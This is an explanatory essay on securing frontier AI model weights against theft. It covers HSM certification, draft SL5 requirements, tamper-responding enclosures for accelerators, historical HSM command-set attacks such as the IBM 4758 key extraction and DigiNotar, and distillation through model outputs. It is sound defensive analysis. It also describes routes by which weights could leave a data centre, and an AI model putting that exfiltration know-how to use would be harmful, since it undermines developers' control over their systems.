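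The aim of making an attack cost more than the attacker would gain works well for bank transfers, since a criminal has no reason to spend $2 million to steal $1 million. It is much harder to apply to a frontier model, because nobody can say how much a government would pay for one.

Gekker and colleagues conclude that FIPS 140-3 is a foundation for tamper resistance, but that its scope did not explicitly include state attackers. They call for new specifications for withstanding OC5, including defences against power and electromagnetic analysis. They also say that standards with concrete requirements for SL3 to SL5 still need to be developed.

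There is no official mapping between FIPS levels and SLs. A FIPS Level 3 HSM could reasonably be part of a system at SL2 or any higher level, but using one does not by itself put a developer at any of those levels.

For states, the strongest attackers, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests the lower goal of making tampering detectable rather than preventing it, much as international inspectors do with nuclear material. That is reasonable when the worry is a government breaking an agreement about its own chips, because the evidence lets others respond. It is a poor fallback for protecting weights, because detecting a theft does not recover the stolen copy.

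### The draft SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues have started to turn RAND's top security level into requirements. They describe the attacker as an operation comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. It spends years on the task with a budget of up to $1 billion, and uses state infrastructure and access built up over decades. They envision a lab that is close to fully automating AI research.

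Their draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls for information systems. An overlay keeps the catalogue's text, adds guidance and fills in blanks. For example, the catalogue requires two people to approve certain actions but lets each organisation decide which ones. The draft emphasises operations involving the protected models or their keys. It also requires at least one of the two people approving any action on the weights to have passed the strictest vetting. This format suits organisations that already follow the NIST catalogue, because they can see what is new.

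The overlay deliberately covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and new chip features, so that labs could still reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It omits many ordinary controls, and later versions are due to build on a US defence baseline for sensitive cloud systems. An organisation could therefore meet every requirement in the current draft and still fall short of SL5.

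Thiergart and colleagues mention FIPS Level 3 only as the minimum for the encryptors between sites. Each link needs two encryptors in a row from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. They list as an open question whether Level 3 is sufficient even there against their attacker, or whether the links need NSA Type 1 equipment, a higher standard available to the US government and its contractors. Since Level 3 may be too weak for these links, it gives little assurance for the hardware that holds the decrypted weights.

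### What the law requires

US federal agencies must follow FIPS 140-3 wherever they use cryptography to protect sensitive information, including in systems that contractors run for them. The standard is voluntary for private companies. Neither of the two main sets of rules for frontier developers, in the EU and California, requires a FIPS level for weights.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary way to show compliance, requires developers that sign it to set a security goal naming the attackers they intend to stop, including outside groups that do not work for a state, insiders and any others they expect. Like RAND, the code defines security by the attackers to be stopped, but it does not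 use RAND's numbered levels. An appendix to the code lists measures such as encrypting stored weights, keeping the keys in a security chip and using confidential computing where it is available. The code exempts a model from these commitments if a more capable one is already free to download, since stealing the weaker model would gain a thief little.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law sets no minimum level of protection. Developers must report the theft of weights when it results in death or injury, so they might not have to report a theft that has not yet hurt anyone.

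I think of these as rules about honesty more than about hardware, and they make the exact wording of a developer's security claims important.

### Reading a claim about FIPS Level 3 hardware

If an AI company truthfully announces that its "weights are protected by FIPS Level 3 hardware", it most likely uses envelope encryption and keeps the master key in a validated HSM. This is good practice, but it leaves several questions open.

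1. The company may have strong protection for the decrypted weights in its accelerators, or none.
2. FIPS Level 3 may be the overall grade or only the grade for physical security. "Compliant" or "designed to meet" can mean that no laboratory has tested the product. The certificate may also be an old one, since NIST planned to move the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to a historical list in September 2026.
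3. The company may be running different firmware from the version the laboratory tested, or using the HSM outside its approved mode.
4. Any number of people and servers may be able to obtain the data key. FIPS Level 3 requires users to identify themselves individually, but the company decides how many to authorise.
5. Other copies may exist, such as checkpoints, backups and files on researchers' machines. RAND counts less secure copies among its 38 routes to theft.
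6. The company has not named an attacker. Its arrangement might stop a burglar who steals the HSM but do little against an insider with access to the weights, or against a state.

A more useful announcement would give the certificate number and the grade in each area. It would also say how many people and servers can obtain the data key, whether the encryption covers every checkpoint and backup, and which class of attacker the company expects to stop. Little of that would help a thief, and anyone could check the certificate on NIST's website in a few minutes.

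## Building a tamper-responding enclosure around AI chips

The IBM 4758, a plug-in server card released in August 1997, earned the world's first FIPS Level 4 certificate, as Smith, Perez and colleagues report in *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*.

IBM still sells successors to the 4758, but the 4758 has the best public documentation. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) counted four devices on sale with the top FIPS 140 rating, from IBM and a company called Private Machines, and found little public information about how any of them resist tampering. The 4758, a 1990s design, is therefore still the natural starting point for building a similar enclosure around an AI chip.

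### How the IBM 4758 protects its secrets

IBM's engineers expected some of these cards to end up with the people most likely to attack them. One example was electronic cash, where the card stores its owner's balance and the owner would profit from changing it.

Smith and Weingart (1998), in *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*, decided against relying on tamper evidence. They feared that a well-funded attacker could open a card, modify it and reassemble it well enough to fool trained analysts. They also doubted that anyone suitable would examine the card, because the customer usually lacks the skill and may be the attacker, while the manufacturer has the skill but may not want the liability for a wrong verdict. So they built a card that detects an attack and responds immediately.

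The basic sensor is a grid of conductors, which a monitoring circuit checks for breaks, short circuits and changes in conductivity. IBM used several layers of grid, folded around the circuit board like gift wrap. The only cable leaves through the folds, because an ordinary connector would have needed a hole. IBM then embedded the package in a hard resin. The conductors are non-metallic and closely resemble the resin, so an attacker has trouble finding them and can hardly cut the resin without disturbing them. A grounded metal shield around the whole package reduces the electromagnetic signals that leak out.

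The secrets are stored in a small memory that needs constant power. A battery supplies it when the server is off, and also runs the sensors. When the circuit detects tampering, it connects the memory's power supply to ground and cuts off its other lines so that no current can leak back in. The card's main processor plays no part in this. *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor* (Dyer, Lindemann and colleagues, 2001) explains that a software response would have been too slow and unreliable.

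An attacker might try to stop the erasure from working instead of evading the sensors. Very cold memory can keep its contents without power, and ionising radiation can have a similar effect. The card therefore monitors its surroundings, and its response depends on what has changed. The table combines the rules in Smith and Weingart's paper with those in Weingart's 1999 slides, *4758 PCI Cryptographic Adapter/Secure Processor*.

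| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| Grid broken, shorted or altered | Erase the secrets |
| Supply voltage too low for correct operation | Hold the processor in reset until the voltage recovers |
| Supply voltage above the safe limit | Erase |
| Temperature above the operating range | Hold in reset |
| Temperature above the storage limit, or below a preset minimum | Erase |
| Significant ionising radiation | Erase |
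| Battery low | Warn |
| Battery failed | Erase |

A memory cell that holds the same value for years can retain a physical trace of it, so the card's software periodically inverts the stored data.

One of IBM's solutions matters especially for AI chips. The card also stored programs and larger files in flash memory, which keeps data without power. Dyer and colleagues note that no tamper-responding device can be sure of having enough power left to erase flash. The card therefore encrypted any sensitive data there and kept the key in the small battery-backed memory. Erasing the key made the encrypted data unreadable, however much there was.

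Smith and Weingart wrote that "no provably tamper-proof system exists" and described physical security as a race between defender and attacker. *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, a web page about an attack through the card's command interface, still describes the card as physically secure, with no known successful physical attack. Petrie and Aarne likewise knew of no public break of the Level 4 devices on sale in 2025, but they thought states could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that outsiders cannot easily estimate.

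### What changes with an AI accelerator

The 4758 contained a 66 MHz processor of a type that uses a few watts, but its sealed package still made heat hard to remove, which limited how fast IBM could run the components. Nvidia's B200 accelerator produces up to 1,200 watts of heat. A thick layer of resin around it would trap so much of that heat that the chip would have to shut down almost at once.

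Petrie and Aarne describe two ways to enclose an AI chip while still cooling it. A shield between the chip and its cooling plate would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well. An enclosure that also contains the cooling plate can be sturdier, but the coolant or its heat must then pass through the wall. Air could enter through metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path inside, while radio sensors check the foam's shape. With liquid cooling, the liquid inside could circulate in a closed loop and transfer its heat at the wall. These are ideas rather than tested products, but the closed loop looks better because it needs no openings for air.

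An enclosure protects only what is inside it, so anything sensitive on the links leaving it needs encryption. The 4758 communicated with its server through one thin cable, whereas Nvidia's older H100 accelerator moves about 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink, its direct connection to other accelerators, and 128 gigabytes a second over PCIe, the standard connection to the rest of the server.

The weights are in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. Nvidia's H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with this memory. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) explain in *CloakLM* that Nvidia's confidential computing controls which programs may read the memory but leaves the weights there in plaintext. An attacker who probes the hardware directly could bypass the access controls and read the weights.

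Petrie and Aarne's figures suggest that encrypting the H100's memory would use about 11% of the chip's computing capacity, which is less discouraging than the claim that encryption would slow every memory access prohibitively. They assume that standard encryption, including a check that nobody has altered the data, takes about 75 simple operations per byte. At 3 terabytes a second, that is 225 trillion operations a second, out of the 1,980 trillion the H100 can perform. The same method gives about 3% for NVLink and 0.5% for PCIe. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated encryption circuits would probably do better. Memory encryption therefore looks feasible despite the computation it requires, but a manufacturer competing on speed has little reason to add it until customers ask.

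Plaintext memory also weakens the tamper response, because erasing one small key no longer makes everything unreadable. The device would have to overwrite a hundred gigabytes or more, using the processor that the attacker may be interfering with, or cut the power and wait for the contents to fade. With encrypted memory, it could erase a 32-byte key instead, as the 4758 does for its flash.

Current AI accelerators don't have tamper-responding enclosures. Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial threat models for accelerators exclude physical attacks. On Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, memory isolation and code checking also depend on a protected area of the server's ordinary processor, so a flaw there can expose the accelerator. Their draft standard would require the accelerator itself to deny the server access. Under the draft, developers should approach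 chip makers while a design is still at the architecture stage, because these features take years to develop. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which came out of a workshop that included hardware security researchers, lists protection against attackers as capable as states among the open challenges.

CloakLM, a software stopgap from Jain and colleagues, scatters a model's weights across the accelerator's memory so that someone who copies the raw contents gets them scrambled. It ran at close to normal speed in their tests. They say it is meant to make attacks harder, not to keep the weights secret, and anyone who takes over the server can find out how to reassemble them. It is a reasonable addition for a company renting accelerators in someone else's data centre, but it does not replace encryption.

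### Where to put the boundary

Petrie and Aarne list possible enclosures, from one around a single chip to one around a whole data centre. The choice of enclosure determines which traffic crosses its boundary. The percentages below, calculated from their estimates, are the computation needed for encryption as a share of an H100's computing power.

| Boundary | What needs encryption on the way out | Approximate cost | Main difficulty |
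|---|---|---|---|
| Chip: the processor without its memory | Memory traffic and every link | 15% | Heat has to pass straight through the shield |
| Board: one accelerator with its memory | NVLink and PCIe | 4% | Cooling has to cross the wall |
| Tray: several accelerators | PCIe, and any NVLink traffic that leaves the tray | 0.5% to 4% | One failure can affect the whole tray |
| Rack: dozens of accelerators | Network traffic to other racks and to storage | 0.5% or less | Something inside will often need repair |
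| Building | Connections to other sites, and drives that people carry out | Almost none per chip | Many people and machines are inside |

The range for a tray reflects two server designs. Some servers contain eight accelerators that communicate directly with one another, so NVLink traffic stays inside. In Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators, each tray sends its NVLink traffic through separate switches elsewhere in the rack, so enclosing a single tray would save almost nothing. Some network switches also perform calculations on the data passing through them, so they have to decrypt it and need their own enclosures.

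A small enclosure limits what a successful attacker gets. The 1 TB model from the earlier example would need at least six accelerators with 192 GB of memory each, so if each accelerator had its own chip or board enclosure, an attacker would have to defeat six enclosures to get the whole model. A single enclosure around a rack of 72 such accelerators has room for about a dozen complete copies.

Small enclosures would also need to be opened less often for repairs. If each accelerator has a 2% chance each year of a fault that needs hands-on repair, an enclosure around eight accelerators would have a 15% yearly chance of needing to be opened, and one around 72 would have a 77% chance. Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody ever open a closed enclosure, and suggest installing spare accelerators that take over as others fail. At the assumed rate, a sealed rack of 72 would lose about seven accelerators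 in five years. Spares work well where every accelerator connects through central switches, as in the NVL72, but less well in the grid layout that Google uses for its own chips, where one dead chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours.

Large enclosures are easier to build because they do not have to fit a particular chip. A developer can also put a simple barrier around the rack and a stronger one around each chip, so that an attacker has to get equipment through the first before starting on the second.

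### The secure weight module

Gekker and colleagues propose a secure weight module (SWM) whose accelerator could only run inference. It would have a limited instruction set, with no operating system, no drivers and no general-purpose commands that an intruder could use to copy data.

The chip's memory would have two separate parts, a write-once store for the weights and another for inputs, intermediate results and outputs. Fixed pathways between them would let the processor use the weights in calculations but not copy them into the part that holds the outputs. An independent monitor would raise a fault if the chip performed an invalid operation. A conventional accelerator, by contrast, can run any program, including one that copies its own memory to the outside.

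This simplicity also helps with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification. Small devices are far easier to verify than a commercial GPU with billions of transistors. Gekker and colleagues hope that a fixed-purpose accelerator would be simple enough to verify, but nobody has yet shown that it would be.

Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that an enclosure able to resist tampering by states would take 18 months to 4 years to develop. The module would also need a new inference accelerator chip, and Petrie and Aarne mention reports that major changes to Nvidia's designs take about three years to reach customers. The two efforts could overlap, but the proposal's expectation that a full module would take several years seems realistic, and finishing one this decade would require an early start.

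A frontier model will not fit in one accelerator, so several modules would have to exchange intermediate results over very fast encrypted links. Gekker and colleagues aim to lose less than 10% of performance and expect the custom accelerator to be a bigger obstacle than the security features. That is plausible, since Nvidia has spent decades making its chips fast and a newcomer would start far behind.

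The other problem is that the module has to change over time. Developers release new models every few months, so it will need a way to clear the write-once store for the next one. It will also need firmware updates, which alter the measurements that outsiders use to recognise a genuine module. A command that clears the store without reading it would be fairly safe. An update mechanism is riskier, because whoever can install new firmware may be able to remove the restrictions that justify using the device. The proposal addresses this partly by requiring hardware to enforce the core protections, so that no software can turn them off.

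### The flexHEG enclosure

Petrie and Aarne's flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would let an AI developer prove to others how it uses its accelerators, for example under a treaty. The design is also useful for protecting weights because it has to withstand attacks by the accelerator's owner.

A small guarantee processor, whose design outsiders can inspect, checks what the accelerator is doing. A secure enclosure around both prevents the owner from disconnecting or altering the guarantee processor. In the strongest version, the guarantee processor sits on the only route for data into and out of the accelerator, where it can encrypt everything that leaves and control which other accelerators receive the keys. It does not have to trust the accelerator's internal workings.

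They consider the same kind of conductive mesh that IBM used, plus radio measurements and sensors for light, voltage and temperature. They suggest several independent sensors, each able to trigger the response, so that disabling one would not prevent it. Another option is to derive a secret key from the mesh's own electrical properties, so that damaging the mesh makes the key unrecoverable. This needs no battery, but producing the key can take seconds, while an active sensor can respond in milliseconds, so the two would work best together.

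The right response to tampering depends on what the enclosure is for. Protecting data only requires erasing the data and keys and making sure that everyone else stops trusting the device. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator send a frequent signal confirming that all is well, and that someone investigate any that stop signaling. Enforcing a promise about future use requires destroying the accelerator, because an owner who defeats the guarantee processor would otherwise have an unrestricted chip. Options include a capacitor that discharges into the chip and a reactive film that burns it.

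A developer protecting its own weights has an easier problem, because it wants the enclosure to work and can post guards beside it. The problem gets harder, and a flexHEG-style enclosure becomes much more relevant, when the developer rents accelerators abroad or a government might seize them.

Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimated that features built into the chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unprotected accelerators in frontier AI work, which from 2025 means late 2028 at the earliest. They therefore looked at parts that a third party could add to existing machines. The most promising is a replacement for the network card, which already handles traffic between servers and often has encryption circuits. By itself, the replacement would do little to protect the weights, because NVLink traffic and the accelerator's memory would remain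 exposed. Protecting them would require an enclosure around the whole server, which someone would have to fit after the accelerator left the factory, giving an attacker a chance to tamper with the accelerator first.

They guess that developers would typically accept a cost increase of 1% to 2%, rising to 5% if regulations required it and 20% with strong support from senior leaders. By those figures, encrypting the links between accelerators would need a legal requirement, and encrypting memory would need executives seriously worried about theft.

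### The building as the enclosure

Banks avoided much of this difficulty by keeping HSMs in rooms that they watched. *Tamper Resistance*, a 1996 paper by the security researchers Ross Anderson and Markus Kuhn, explains that a service engineer could have disabled the protection on an older bank module during one visit and extracted the keys on the next. Banks did not consider this a problem because they also controlled service visits closely.

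RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* extends that approach to AI. The facility it describes aims for SL5 and protects the algorithms and the users' data as well as the weights. Data diodes control what passes between its partitions. They are typically optical fibres with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no software flaw can make data flow backwards.

A service needs a path in for questions and a path out for answers. With diodes, an attacker who breaks in through the path for questions cannot use it to send weights out. Weights could still leave through the path for answers, so the developer has to control it in other ways, such as the bandwidth cap described earlier.

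RAND would have engineers carry the security requirements from the initial concept through to the circuits and leave out every feature the facility does not need. It would also use formally verified protocols for exchanges between partitions and formally verify the most critical components. A formal proof rules out whole classes of design error, but it applies only to the design, not to the cable or chip a contractor installs.

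The main advantage is time, since RAND recommends starting detailed design and prototypes now. However, a facility with fixed software is unsuitable for research or for a product that changes every week.

Like the banks, the building also depends on controlling visits, but on a much larger scale. A site with 100,000 accelerators and the 2% yearly repair rate assumed above would need about 2,000 repairs a year, or five or six a day. Each repair puts a person with tools next to hardware that holds plaintext weights. Thiergart and colleagues' draft borrows from the US rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive government secrets. It calls for double-door entrances that let one person through at a time, shielded racks around the machines that process the weights, and a rule that nobody works alone in the protected area. These measures work well against an outsider or one bribed technician.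 Two technicians working for the same government would still be a serious threat, so it would help to erase the weights from any machine before anyone opens it.

### False alarms

A tamper-responding device has to act before it can confirm an attack, so it will sometimes respond by mistake. Smith and Weingart mention cold storage and badly handled battery changes as causes of accidental erasure in the 4758.

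If a developer has 10,000 enclosures, each with a 0.1% chance of a false trigger in any year, about ten would erase or disable themselves each year. Twenty or more would do so by chance in fewer than one year in 200, so a year with twenty would suggest a faulty batch or an attack.

The fleet could easily absorb ten losses from false alarms. If each enclosure contains one accelerator at an assumed price of $40,000, replacing all ten would cost $400,000, while the fleet is worth $400 million. The fleet would already need about 200 ordinary repairs a year at the assumed 2% rate, so the false alarms would add little disruption.

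The bigger danger is that many enclosures trigger at once. The figure of ten a year applies only if they fail independently, but a cooling failure could overheat every enclosure in a hall within minutes. If the response destroys the accelerators, one broken pump could do more damage than decades of individual false alarms. A saboteur trying to stop a rival's AI work could cause this without getting into any enclosure. IBM's graded responses are a sensible precaution because they stop the processor when the temperature first rises and erase only at a more extreme limit.

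Tamper evidence cannot undo a theft, so a developer protecting weights should have the enclosure erase the keys when it detects tampering. A false alarm then does little harm because the developer has encrypted copies of the weights elsewhere and can load them again. Destroying the accelerator adds no protection for the weights and makes accidents and sabotage much worse. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying past use of accelerators under an agreement, as long as inspectors can examine the devices and would notice large-scale tampering.

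After an erasure, the owner has to decide whether to use the device again. IBM found no safe way to tell a card that had erased itself by accident from one that an attacker had opened and rebuilt, because everything inside an erased card is visible to anyone who takes it apart. Its engineers designed a procedure for reviving erased cards, which would have given each one a new certificate recording its history, but IBM's product support team chose not to offer it. A developer whose accelerators never leave a guarded building with cameras has better evidence than IBM did, so it could reasonably revive some of them. It would be wiser to scrap any that erased themselves in transit or in someone else's data centre.

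Staff may also stop taking alarms seriously. If a real attack happens once in ten years and false alarms happen ten times a year, about 99% of alarms will be false, and a technician who has seen thirty harmless ones may dismiss the next one. The developer can reduce that risk by having someone outside the repair team examine every erased device, which is little work at ten a year.

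## Limiting what an authorised user can make the device do

A tamper-responding enclosure reacts to drills, heat and X-rays, but not to commands from a user with a valid login, because the device is built to carry out such commands. In some of the best-documented HSM failures, the attacker used only permitted commands.

### How keys got out of an intact IBM 4758

In November 2001, the Cambridge researchers Richard Clayton and Mike Bond published *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, about the card that had earned the first FIPS Level 4 certificate. They attacked the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), the banking software that IBM supplied free with the card, which defines the commands a bank's computers can send the card.

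With about 20 minutes of access to the card, a standard $995 circuit board and about two days of computing, Clayton and Bond could extract every key that the CCA allowed users to export. IBM had designed the system to prevent any single person from doing this, but an insider with the right key-handling permissions could. Clayton and Bond estimated that three or four people in a bank would have those permissions.

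Some of those keys would have let a thief calculate the PINs of thousands of customers from their account numbers. The theft would leave no trace on the card, so the bank would learn of it only when customers complained about missing money.

The attack did not contradict the card's certificate. According to Clayton and Bond's answers to common questions, the hardware and firmware had FIPS Level 4 validation and the operating system had Level 3, but nobody had validated the CCA, which provides the commands a bank uses. They asked what assurance a bank gets from a certificate that can leave out those commands. The certificate was useful evidence that a thief with a drill would probably fail, but it did not cover a dishonest manager misusing the commands.

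### Why safe commands can be unsafe together

*API-Level Attacks on Embedded Systems* (Bond and Anderson, 2001) sets out the general principle that sending a security device valid commands in an unexpected order can break the policy its designer intended.

The same thing can happen in an office. A bank might let one clerk both update customers' addresses and order replacement cards. Each task is routine, but together they let the clerk send a customer's card to his own home. Checking each permission separately would not reveal the problem.

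Clayton and Bond called the faults they used "specification level" faults, meaning that the software did what IBM had specified. A laboratory that tested each command against its description could therefore have passed every command.

The CCA had about 150 commands, which allow 22,500 sequences of two commands, 3.4 million of three and 76 billion of five, before counting the different keys and data a user could supply each time. That is too many to check by hand. A simpler module from the company Prism had about 25 commands, which allow fewer than 10 million sequences of five. Cutting the number of commands to a sixth cuts the number of five-command sequences by a factor of nearly 8,000.

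Command sets grow because customers want new features and old equipment has to keep working. The computer scientist Roger Needham called this "the inevitable evolution of the Swiss army knife". In the CCA, a mode for compatibility with an older, weaker form of encryption helped make the attack possible. The Visa Security Module, a 1980s device for protecting PINs, had a different problem. It treated two kinds of key as the same type, so it accepted one where its designers expected the other. Bond and Anderson found that flaw with a program that worked out the possible results of every combination of conversions between key types.

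A harmless command can also become dangerous when it is repeated many times. Bond's *Attacks on Cryptoprocessor Transaction Sets* showed this for the command that generates a new key. Finding a particular key of the old 56-bit type takes about 2<sup>55</sup> guesses on average. If the device has generated 65,536 such keys and any of them would serve the attacker, the work falls by the same factor, to about 2<sup>39</sup> guesses. In 2001, that took a few days on a home computer. Modern keys are far too long for this attack, but designers still have to consider what happens when someone uses a command tens of thousands of times.

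Splitting a key among more people did not always help either. The CCA let a bank divide a key among several holders, but it had only two kinds of permission, one for the holder of the first part and one for everybody else. Bond and Anderson pointed out that the first holder and any one of the others could together load a key of their choice. If a bank split a key among five people, any of four pairs could do this, though the bank might have expected a thief to need all five.

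### What testing found in PKCS #11 tokens

Under PKCS #11, the common interface in the signing example at the start, even a rogue program should not be able to reveal a key marked as sensitive. *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens* (Bortolozzo, Centenaro, Focardi and Steel, 2010) reports tests of this protection on 17 commercial tokens. Nine were vulnerable, and the other eight had severely restricted functions.

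The team wrote a program called Tookan, which works out what a token can do and builds a mathematical model of its commands. A model checker, which systematically searches the states a system can reach, then looks for any sequence of commands that reveals a protected key. If it finds one, Tookan tries it on the real token.

The project page at Ca' Foscari University of Venice reports that every device that let users export sensitive keys in encrypted form was vulnerable. The remaining devices avoided the attacks by not offering that function, so their owners could not back up a key on a second device.

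The team later tested another token, which brought the count to 10 vulnerable out of 18, according to Steel's slides, *The Tookan device API analyser*. In six of the ten, the first flaw that Tookan found was that the token returned a sensitive key in readable form, which the standard forbids. In one, it was that a key marked as unextractable was readable. In only three did the first flaw come from combining commands. So the study is better evidence that manufacturers broke explicit rules than that combinations are the main danger. The tested devices were USB sticks and smart cards, not the larger HSMs that a data centre would use. Steel mentioned "interesting results" from tests on HSMs but gave no figures.

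### How vendors and researchers responded

IBM had known about this type of attack for almost a year when Clayton and Bond published, and its September 2001 manual showed no sign of a fix. IBM released one in February 2002, three months after publication. The new version stops whoever checks that a key is correct from altering it, and users from exporting full-strength keys under weaker ones. IBM let customers switch these fixes off so that they could install the new version for other reasons.

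Anderson writes in *Security Engineering* that he and his students spent much effort attacking the 4758 between 2000 and 2005. He says that a successor, the 4765, is not hugely different apart from fixes for some of the bugs they found.

The token makers had at least five months' warning before publication. RSA issued a security advisory and Aladdin sent a two-page reply, but Steel reported minimal responses from the rest. Boeing and a large British bank licensed Tookan, which suggests some customers preferred to do their own testing.

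Researchers also tried to prove that a command set is safe. Delaune, Kremer and Steel (2010), in *Formal Analysis of PKCS#11 and Proprietary Extensions*, modelled an interface in which users can change a key's settings, so the available commands can change over time. They also showed when a program can always determine whether an attack exists in their model. Focardi and his colleagues published a configuration of PKCS #11 that they had found secure and that needed no new cryptography, and demonstrated it on a software simulator.

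Both results apply to a model of the commands. A token that broke the rules by returning a readable key would be insecure even if the model were sound, so a buyer needs both the proof and a test of the actual device.

### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that signs certificates confirming which public key belongs to which website. Browsers around the world trusted its signatures. It kept its signing keys in HSMs in a physically secured room, and staff activated the keys with smartcards.

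*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the official investigation by the security company Fox-IT, reports that an intruder broke into DigiNotar's web servers through outdated software on 17 June 2011. By 1 July the intruder had reached the part of the network that contained the signing servers, and on 10 July issued the first false certificate.

An HSM would sign only with a key that someone had activated, so controlling the servers was not enough to issue false certificates. However, some keys were always active so that the servers could regularly and automatically publish signed lists of cancelled certificates. The intruder could therefore issue false certificates without copying a key. The investigators identified 531 of them and considered the list incomplete.

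An attacker used a fraudulent certificate for Google's websites to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. By 20 September, DigiNotar was bankrupt.

The intruder compromised all eight signing servers, but the investigators could rule out false certificates from only one. That server issued certificates for card payments in shops, and its smartcard had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout. For the other servers, DigiNotar had no record of when anyone had used the cards. The HSMs stored logs only briefly and lost them whenever switched off. The manufacturer recommended a separate log server, but DigiNotar had not set one up. It remained unclear exactly how the keys came to be active.

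Cutting off an intruder stops further misuse of a key but does not undo what the key has already signed. DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July and cancelled the false certificates it knew about, but it missed the Google certificate, which stayed valid until 29 August. For 198 of the 531 false certificates, the investigators found only log entries and could not tell which serial numbers to cancel. DigiNotar eventually had to reject every certificate not on a list of known genuine ones.

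A model that serves customers around the clock has to stay available, like the keys that were always active, so the developer cannot lock it away between requests. The developer can lock away models it rarely uses, such as archived versions or a dangerous model awaiting tests, by requiring a person with a card to make each one available and then withdraw it. It can also send a record of every request to a machine that the model's servers cannot alter, which would have made the DigiNotar investigation much easier.

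### Whoever can log in

The security blog Unmitigated Risk argues that networked and cloud HSMs have moved the weak point from the device to the login. It says HSMs date from an era when one company owned the device, the computer beside it and the private network around both. Network-connected HSMs appeared only around 1999. In a cloud, another company runs the computers, and its administrators can usually get the secret that an application uses to log in. Anyone with that secret can use the HSM to sign or decrypt. The blog adds that some HSMs let an administrator add new users to a customer's virtual HSM.

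The post relies on experience and reasoning rather than a count of incidents, but its argument is convincing. DigiNotar shows that the danger existed before cloud HSMs were common. The author concedes that a cloud key service can be better than a company's own HSM in some ways, because it can restrict each user and limit the rate of requests.

Limiting what an authorised user can do matters even more for envelope encryption than for signing. DigiNotar's intruder had to request a signature for every false certificate, but an intruder with the login of a server that loads a model needs only one request, for the data key, so misusing this command is as bad as stealing the key.

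The blog cites the theft of a Microsoft signing key, apparently from a copy of a program's memory, and suggests the inexpensive remedy of keeping such keys in a separate process with a very simple interface. An attacker who took over the main program could then only send requests to that process. A developer can protect model weights in the same way, by separating the software that handles customers' requests from the software that holds the weights. This would not stop an attacker who took over the whole machine, but it would stop many lesser attacks.

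### Composition attacks on accelerators

Accelerators also have a command interface, through which the server sends them small programs called kernels. These multiply large tables of numbers, move data between areas of memory and so on. In Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard, accelerators that hold protected weights run only kernels with a valid signature.

Signatures alone do not solve the problem, because an attacker who controls the server can still choose the order in which approved kernels run. The 4758 had the same problem, in that an attacker could combine individually authorised operations to get data out. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it.

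One of two possible remedies comes from Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for AI chips in which the chip's own firmware checks that tasks run in an approved sequence. The server's main processor is outside the trusted part of the system, so an attacker who controls the server cannot reorder the work. This approach needs the chip maker's cooperation.

The other remedy is to merge many small kernels into a few large ones, called fused kernels, and verify that none of them leaks data alone or in combination. A developer could do this without the chip maker's help, though the software would be more complex. Verification is easier because the server has fewer kernels to rearrange, just as Prism's 25 commands were easier to analyse than IBM's 150.

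Either remedy would suit a finished model that runs the same calculation billions of times. But researchers constantly write new kernels, and each would need its own approval and analysis. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether these methods are feasible for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability.

### What the answers give away

An accelerator that ran only safe sequences would still return answers, and someone could train an imitation of the model on them, a technique called distillation. The new model has different weights but behaves like the original on the kinds of question the imitator asked. Developers also use distillation legitimately to make small, cheap versions of their own large models.

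The imitator still has to pay for training and needs a reasonable model to start from, and the copy is usually weaker than the original, especially on subjects the questions did not cover. A thief who steals the weights has none of these problems, but an imitator can use an ordinary customer account instead of breaking in.

Bandwidth caps offer little protection here. A million answers of 1,000 words each, at six bytes a word, come to 6 gigabytes, less than 1% of the 1 TB weight file in the earlier example. A cap of 250 kilobits a second would stretch the theft of that file to a year, but an imitator could collect the answers in just over two days.

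Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among a developer's critical assets because outsiders could use them to distil or reverse-engineer the model. To save bandwidth, they suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer is sent out. This should also make distillation harder, since an imitator learns more from worked steps than from a bare conclusion. For the same reason, a developer can withhold the probabilities that the model assigned to each possible next word.

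### Why a proof is available for signatures

For many signature methods, cryptographers can prove that anyone who could forge a signature after seeing, say, a million genuine ones could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be infeasible. The proof puts an upper limit on the forger's chance of success, and a longer key lowers that limit. The limit holds only if the problem really is hard and the device carries out the method correctly.

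Bandwidth caps on inference rely on the fact that an answer cannot reveal more bits about the weights than it contains. A 1,000-word answer takes up 48,000 bits, so copying all eight trillion bits of the example model exactly would take at least 167 million such answers, or fewer if the thief could make do with a compressed version.

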